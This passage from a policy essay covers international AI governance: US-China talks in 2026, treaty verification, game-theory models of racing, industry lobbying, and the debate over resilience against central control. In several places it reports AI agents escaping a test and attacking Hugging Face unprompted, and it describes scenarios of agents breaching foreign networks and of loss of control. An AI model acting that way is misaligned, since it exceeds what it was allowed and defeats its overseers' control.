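The inspectors also have to know that the model in that room is the one the company uses. To show this, the company's ordinary data centres would produce a "cryptographic commitment", a short code that works like a fingerprint of a file. Anyone can later check that a file matches the code, but the code does not reveal the file's contents. Britain's AI Security Institute has taken part in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy nonprofit, to run safety tests confidentially. A treaty would need confidential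 testing to work between rivals, on a much larger scale.

Military AI would be much harder to inspect. Harack and colleagues think governments can verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and that verification would still be limited after five years of work. They advise countries to build AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit without seeing anything else. Even an agreement that left out weapons and covered only data centres would have a large gap if it exempted the military and intelligence work done there.

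Even a list of data centres is sensitive, as Iran's fears about its nuclear sites show. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. That precedent is encouraging for the United States and China, which can deter each other. A smaller country without nuclear weapons or a powerful ally might reasonably want more protection before handing over a list.

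Countries would also have to decide who does the checking. They may find it easier to trust a neutral agency with their secrets, but such an agency has no spy satellites or intelligence service of its own and would depend on its members for tips. Trust is also a problem with the measuring devices, because China and the United States would each suspect the other's sensors of spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals use identical, simple devices with published designs, and perhaps develop them together. Researchers from both countries have begun to discuss this. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) considers how the two sides could do research on verification that both would trust.

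No system would catch every violation, and earlier arms control treaties did not require that. In 1988 US Secretary of State George Shultz asked senators to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles. He told them, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but judged that the treaty's layers of inspection were enough. A missed missile would have been one weapon among thousands. Governments might demand more certainty about AI if they thought a single hidden project could produce superintelligence.

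## Why have governments not gone further?

An inspection system helps only governments that want an agreement. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and each government worries about what the other would do with a lead in AI. Slow progress is usually blamed on this rivalry, which does explain much of it. But rivalry doesn't explain why the United States still has no federal law requiring companies to report an escaped AI agent, since such a law would do little to help China.

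### When does it pay to hold back?

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to restrain frontier development or to race. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. A country that races alone gets 4, because it gains a lead, and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. (The numbers are invented to make the reasoning easier to follow.)

Now suppose that racing, whether by one country or both, could also lead to a disaster that hurts both, such as a loss of control over AI, and that the expected harm to each country is 2.

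| United States | China | Payoffs without shared harm (US, China) | Payoffs with shared harm (US, China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Races | Restrains | 4, 0 | 2, −2 |
| Restrains | Races | 0, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Races | Races | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without the shared harm, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China can reason the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can put much trust in a promise to hold back, because the other would gain by breaking it.

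With the shared harm, the best choice depends on what the other country will do. If the United States thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back, its expected payoffs are:

- restraint: 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2
- racing: 2p − 1(1 − p) = 3p − 1

If a country sees a 60% chance that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 1.0 to it and racing 0.8. At 40%, restraint is worth nothing and racing 0.2. The two are equal at 50%, so each country should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In this situation, called an assurance game, two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint can still race because they doubt each other.

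The more dangerous a race is, the less confidence each government needs that its rival will hold back. If the shared harm is h, restraint is the better choice when this confidence, p, is greater than 1/h. A government that puts the harm at 4 needs to be only 25% confident. One that puts it below 1 should race whatever it expects its rival to do, and a rival that knows this should race too. Restraint therefore requires both governments to take the danger seriously.

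A country's promise to hold back gives its rival little assurance. Even a country that secretly plans to race does better if its rival holds back (2 instead of −1), so it would make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. Verification matters so much because it can provide evidence that a cheat could not easily fake.

The game also leaves out a lot. Governments can restrain some kinds of AI and not others, and private companies make many of the decisions. A country with a comfortable lead might give up some of it to work on safety, so a race with a clear leader could be less dangerous than a close one. A government may also misjudge how fast its rival is moving.

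### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

The United States and China first held official talks on AI on May 14, 2024. The talks produced no joint statement or specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years, until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with President Xi to start a new dialogue. Aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements.

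Trump lowered expectations for U.S.-China AI guardrails before Xi's return visit in September, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House that same day, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

The summit did produce two small steps, a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and an agreement to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". According to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications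 between their armed forces. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that they did not reach a formal agreement on AI itself.

Even a government that distrusts its rival has reasons to attend such talks. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) said the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. China could presumably learn about the United States too. In the game, this would help each side estimate p more accurately, though the estimate could go down as well as up.

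Bessent described a fuller agenda on November 10. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects.

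Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal protections but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

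Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the pledge and that neither government has explained how it would work. The governments would have to decide, for example, whether an automatic missile defence system takes "major" action when it shoots down an aircraft.

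As of early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue or confirmed that the incident channel was working. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would happen after an alert?

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the U.S.-China channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes still could not find out who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert.

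Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might well suspect the NSA. A quick message from Washington explaining that it was an accident could prevent retaliation. But American officials would first have to hear about the escape from the company, and in July OpenAI itself took days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

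Beijing would then have to believe the message. A government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident, so the message would be much more convincing if it included evidence that Chinese engineers could check, such as the addresses of the servers involved. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

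A hotline between governments also works only if both sides answer it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and China refused. A hotline for AI might work better if technical staff ran it and used it regularly for minor matters.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends something similar: frequent contact between specialists in government agencies, without bargaining over concessions. It considers it too ambitious for now for the two governments to set red lines on matters such as AI-assisted hacking and stolen models, as the industry analyst Paul Triolo would like. Contact between specialists is probably easier to keep going through a political crisis, but it would not stop either country from racing.

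### Does the United States want to hold back?

Trump's own statements give China little assurance. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told other leaders that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and that he would not allow measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (The Straits Times). He seems to value the payoff from winning more than he fears the shared harm.

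His administration also tightened its limits on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Triolo thinks publicly blaming China's progress on loopholes and theft will make safety talks harder. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety agreement. Both views appear in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

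At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, slowing down would mainly be a matter between him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and that they could work it out. A large lead would give American companies more time for safety. But China would have good reason to see the policy as an attempt to win the race, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. So far, export controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, though nobody can tell what they might have agreed to without the controls.

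The United States also accuses Chinese companies of copying its models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company can, for example, send a rival's chatbot millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. In a memo before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' most advanced AI on a huge scale, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On September 8, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation.

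These accusations make it harder to share safety information, because American officials may fear that it will help Chinese developers. They also weaken a common argument for racing, because if Chinese companies rely heavily on American models, an American slowdown would slow them too. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the United States could slow down at less risk than its politicians usually assume.

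### How much do AI companies spend on politics?

Companies often cite the race with China when they oppose rules at home, and they have plenty of money for lobbying. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the US federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though that covered lobbying on all issues, not only AI.

Election spending is larger. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger rules.

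New York's RAISE Act is probably the clearest example of a law that became weaker after companies lobbied against it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, so the lobbying may not have been the only cause.

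Companies have influenced European rules too. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, as Time magazine revealed the following year. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not automatically classify them as high-risk, although an earlier proposal might have done so. OpenAI won lighter rules but was not exempted, because the final Act still places separate duties on these models.

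Technology leaders reportedly called Trump before he cancelled the signing of his draft order in May 2026, and the final version gave officials much less time with each model. A company can calculate the sales it would lose to a 90-day review, while the people the review might protect do not know who they are and cannot hire a lobbyist. Companies can still be right to object when a rule is badly drafted.

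### Do AI executives want to slow down?

AI executives have disagreed in public for years. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started xAI that year. Amodei has said he would prefer slower progress, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause if everyone else joined. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI.

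Anthropic and OpenAI now say they could slow down if their well-resourced rivals did so too. This condition is hard to meet because every one of those rivals has to hold back. Suppose a company has five serious rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to hold back, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8^5, or about 33%, which is below the 50% needed in the two-country game. To reach 50%, each rival would have to be about 87% likely to hold back. So one or two reluctant companies can stop a pause that most of the industry would accept, unless a government makes it compulsory.

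The disagreement has also affected laws. In 2025 some senators proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it, but Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, lobbied successfully against it. Congress left it out of that December's defence bill, and within days Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The bill was not a safety law, but Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on limits like these on chip sales to China.

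### How much do experts disagree about the danger?

A government looking for a single expert estimate of the risk from AI would have trouble finding one. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more, while many others put it close to zero. The survey is now three years old, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer, but it still shows wide disagreement.

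In the game, this is a disagreement about h. An official who trusts the more worried experts would accept restraint even with little confidence that China would do the same, while one who trusts the least worried would race regardless. Politicians can also choose the experts who support what they already wanted to do.

California's SB 1047 shows how disagreement among experts can hurt a bill's chances. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill in 2024. Other prominent computer scientists opposed it, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and neglected harms AI was already causing. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He then asked Li and other experts to help develop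 an alternative.

Their final report in June 2025 recommended more openness from developers, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. The report influenced SB 53, the narrower law that did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Companies had also lobbied hard against SB 1047, so expert disagreement was not the only reason for the veto, but it let Newsom say he was following scientific advice.

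The report also suggests that governments do not have to wait for experts to agree on whether AI could cause extinction before they act. Disagreement is a weaker excuse for not collecting information about a technology than for not banning it, because experts who disagree about superintelligence can still agree that an official should be told when an AI agent attacks a hospital.

### Slow rules and too few specialists

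The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lawmakers then had to add rules for general-purpose models to a law about particular uses of AI. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal.

Technical standards took even longer. The AI Act relies on European standards bodies to explain in detail how companies can meet its requirements for high-risk systems. The bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring. As a result, a job applicant rejected by a biased AI system in 2026 has less protection than the EU originally promised.

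A law can also become outdated soon after it takes effect. California's SB 53 took effect in 2026, and its compute threshold was too high to cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting a regulator change the threshold, as the EU does, but the regulator then needs staff who know when to change it.

Governments struggle to match what AI companies pay experienced researchers. Most American civil servants on the standard pay scale could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, while leading AI companies offered these researchers several times as much. Britain's institute has recruited well partly by paying more than is usual in government. The EU's AI Office has grown much more slowly than its responsibilities, and many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for choosing the national authorities that would enforce much of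 the Act. That delay was another reason for the postponement.

Staff shortages have also weakened America's chip controls. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that the Commerce Department had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region with several suspected smuggling routes. One person could visit only a few of the buyers, though even with more officers some shipments would have gotten through. The think tank's central estimate was that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, but the true figure could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A training run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days would take 29,000 chips, so 140,000 would be enough for almost five such runs at once.

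### Why has public support produced so little law?

Most Americans want AI regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, 58% of adults worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. So did 56% of AI experts, although they were far more optimistic than the public about the technology.

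But people can support a policy without basing their vote on it. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, very few named AI, and many more named the economy or immigration. A member of Congress risked little by ignoring AI but might face a well-funded opponent for proposing strict rules.

Opinion on a particular bill also depends on how pollsters describe it. In 2024 a group that favours AI regulation found strong support for SB 1047 among Californians, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opposition than support. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before. Newsom could therefore veto it without clearly going against the voters.

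Public opinion has been more effective at blocking legislation than at getting it passed. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the freeze on state AI laws, senators from both parties had heard from governors, parents' groups and musicians who opposed the freeze. Each group had its own reason for wanting states to keep their powers, and they didn't have to agree on what a new law should contain, as a coalition for a federal law would. Unions, consumer groups and a safety group opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft for different reasons. All of them wanted more regulation than the United States had, but they helped defeat the draft, which was the main compromise Congress had produced.

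## Would one coordinated plan be better than many partial ones?

Some people think the lack of a single plan is an advantage. They expect many separate defences, run by different authorities, to hold up better than one system of control that could fail or fall into the wrong hands. Their opponents reply that a careless company in one country can harm people in all the others, so everyone's safety depends on the country with the weakest rules.

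### Resilience instead of control

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against central control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They see AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they think this doesn't require drastic new policies.

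One approach to AI's risks is nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Another is resilience, which prepares society to withstand harm and recover from it, whoever causes it. To guard against a biological attack, nonproliferation would mean keeping capable models away from terrorists, while resilience would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Those checks could also stop a terrorist who had relied on textbooks instead of AI.

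Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it can fail all at once. Knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher controls. If a model leaked anyway, a society that had relied on those controls would have few other defences. With only a few permitted developers, many products would also run on the same model and share its flaws. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s for a similar reason, because most people used Microsoft Windows.

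Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count forecasts of AI catastrophe among these beliefs, since the estimates differ enormously and there are no similar past events to check them against.

They still support a fair amount of regulation, including transparency requirements and incident reporting. Jotwell, a law journal, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. They would rather have several regulators, ideally competing with one another, than one in charge of everything. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control if they are wrong about the future.

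### What have they written about the events of 2026?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is really normal and concluded that its dangers could justify extraordinary government action. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

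They do not reject everything the US government has done. They consider its export controls on chips modest, and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay the risks by only a few months. They think governments should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They also want supporters of stricter controls to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where AI researchers can travel.

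They admit that their own approach, resilience, is much harder to carry out than ordering a few companies to hold back a model. It requires Congress to provide money and many agencies to work well together, and the American government is bad at both.

Their list *At a glance* runs to August 2026, but none of the main essays on it is about the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack gives some support to each side. Hugging Face detected the intruder and recovered, as resilience is supposed to allow. But OpenAI's agents attacked without being told to, whereas the May essay was mostly about people who misuse AI.

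### Why does the United States reject global governance?

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at the UN Security Council in September 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated this in New Delhi the following February, saying that AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries have different needs (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He called international efforts either purely symbolic or "a sacrifice of national self-determination".

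Kratsios also warned that policy focused on safety "entrenches incumbents" and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He argued that centralising power in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He gave nuclear power as an example of a useful technology that countries abandoned out of fear.

These are serious objections, but American policy is less decentralised than they suggest. One of the administration's orders aims to get other countries to adopt American technology, standards and governance models, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Countries that did so would depend on decisions made in Washington. For example, when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, an Indian hospital that relied on either one would have lost it, and India would have had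 no say.

The administration does accept some rules. Kratsios said frameworks that protect the public are needed to earn people's trust, but he wants them to cover particular uses and industries. The United States would also rather cooperate with like-minded countries than through the UN, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

### Would a world regulator help the biggest companies?

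In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the industry to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Critics quickly pointed out that a slowdown among the largest companies could strengthen their position just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Large companies can also afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up cannot. The Civitas Institute adds that officials and executives can collude more easily when an industry has only a few firms.

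However, a few companies could come to control AI even without a regulator. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* concludes that the industry seems likely to become less competitive because the high cost of development favours companies that are already large. A regulator might make this worse, but it could also impose some duties only on large companies, as California does.

The risk of favouring the leaders is probably greatest if the companies organise the slowdown themselves. In *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of outside AI evaluators with bank examiners, arguing that banks listen to examiners because the government can punish the banks. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

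Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of companies and governments. This would make it harder for executives to set the terms, though governments would still have to carry out the assembly's decisions.

### Many overlapping authorities

Political scientists call a system polycentric when many overlapping authorities make rules and none has overall control. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied such systems for decades. In the 1970s, when many reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, she and her colleagues compared departments serving similar neighbourhoods. They found that the small ones generally did as well or better at everyday police work, but that larger organisations had an advantage in specialised services such as crime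 laboratories.

Separate authorities can also learn from one another's mistakes. California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and other governments can now write a better one. If every country had used California's definition, they would all have had the same gap.

But small police departments answer to the people they serve. The residents of a town in Kenya cannot vote out the officials who supervise OpenAI, even though the company's AI agents might attack their hospital. Overlapping authorities therefore seem better suited to matters such as chatbots in schools, where local officials can see the results, than to the training of frontier models.

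### Why would countries need to act together?

Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI's dangers are not "confined to a single nation's border", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He argued that governments should prepare for a permanent loss of control over AI, even if it is unlikely, because scientists do not know how to make AI reliably follow instructions.

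*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, called for strong national regulators as well as international agreements. Three of the co-authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so the idea has support among scientists in both of the leading countries in AI.

Some simple arithmetic shows why one careful company is not enough. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, independently of one another. (These numbers are invented.)

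- The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.
- If one company eliminates its own risk, the chance falls only to about 17%.
- If a common rule halves the risk at all ten, it falls to about 10%.

A common rule that made all ten companies use the same protections could also allow a single flaw to cause ten accidents at once. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this concern about everyone relying on one model. A rule that sets a minimum standard and lets companies choose how to meet it would avoid much of this problem.

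Rules that apply only in some places can also push risky work elsewhere. In December 2016 Uber tested self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, so Uber moved them to Arizona, which had looser rules. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there, and federal investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. An AI company could move its work even more easily by renting computers in another country.

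Countries without frontier AI companies have another reason to want common rules. At the same Security Council meeting, President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud of Somalia called for global standards that all member states would help write, and warned of "digital colonialism". Somalia is too small a market to impose conditions on an American developer. If each government makes its own plan, the plans that affect Somalis most will be made in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. But council members were divided over whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

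Some of the demand for coordination comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI research when necessary. One signatory cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

Amodei and Lifland may disagree about how much international help a slowdown needs. On November 30 Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and seemed to think that slowing down within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that reducing the risks that much would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so China would probably have to slow down too. Both positions depend on how long researchers need to make AI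 safe, which nobody knows.

### How fast will AI advance?

If AI changes society over decades, separate governments have time to notice problems and fix their rules. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people adopt new technology slowly even when it is easy to get. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

They have also tested whether AI can do research that might speed up its own progress. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they and their colleagues gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, according to the abstract of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents gave up on their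 best ideas too early and spent less than half of their budget for using AI models.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge both problems, as well as their own well-known position in the debate. Companies have also released much stronger models since August, so the result may already be out of date. Slow adoption also offers less protection against attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede, an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for a whole organisation to change how it works.

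### Can people repair the damage afterwards?

Cybersecurity is the best evidence for a decentralised approach. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Software companies responded by improving their products and issuing patches faster, and many paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Attackers and defenders could both use free tools that found security holes, but defenders knew their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and that earlier government action might have reduced the harm.

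This worked because a company can usually rebuild a damaged computer system. Amodei fears a much larger attack. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The world might recover from that at enormous cost, but it would not recover from an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control.

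The case for acting early is therefore strongest for a few extreme dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises people who would wait for proof of such harms before regulating, and gives Narayanan and Kapoor as an example. Waiting makes more sense for harms that people can notice and correct in time.

### Who can be trusted with strong powers?

American banking shows how competition between regulators can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some lenders could choose which federal agency supervised them. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it oversaw, so it had a reason to please them. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the office's supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual, which the office also supervised, became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

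Having several AI regulators would be safer if companies could not choose which one to obey. For example, a company that sells in both California and the EU has to obey both, and cannot escape one by registering with the other.

Centralized power can go wrong too, as critics of the action against Anthropic's models warned. A world regulator with similar powers and no court above it would be more dangerous, because companies and citizens could not turn to another country. Strong powers are easier to accept if they are narrow and officials must give reasons that a court can review.

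### What could both sides accept?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, in which Kokotajlo and others forecast extremely fast progress. But people can agree on a policy without agreeing on a forecast. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor sorted their proposals by whether they would still help if AI turned out not to be a normal technology.

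| Proposal | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| More technical experts in government and more international cooperation | Helps | Helps |
| Open models and competing regulators | Helps | Might make AI harder to control |

One critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, rejects their premise but thinks their policy conclusions may be right, because strong defences are even more important for an abnormal technology.

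Governments could also build expertise now and decide on stricter rules later. *Radical Optionality* argues for this on the grounds that AI could transform society within ten years but nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules will work best. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty if governments hire the experts and do not use the approach as a reason to put off every decision.

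Separate legal systems can also share information. The EU AI Act lets European regulators pass what they learn about incidents to their American counterparts, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. However, the regulators can share only what companies report.

A more ambitious compromise would be common minimum rules that each country enforces itself. Governments could agree, for instance, that developers must report escaped agents within a fixed time, but choose their own regulators and fines. Congress would still write the American law, which would answer part of Kratsios's objection about self-determination.

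The Montreal Protocol of 1987 works in much this way. Countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, passed their own laws to do it, and later set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. They have since eliminated about 99% of those chemicals. In 2018 scientists discovered that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising. Measuring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

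Scientists could detect that violation from abroad because the gas drifted across the border. A secret training run releases no similar gas, so enforcing minimum rules for AI would still depend on chip registers and inspections.
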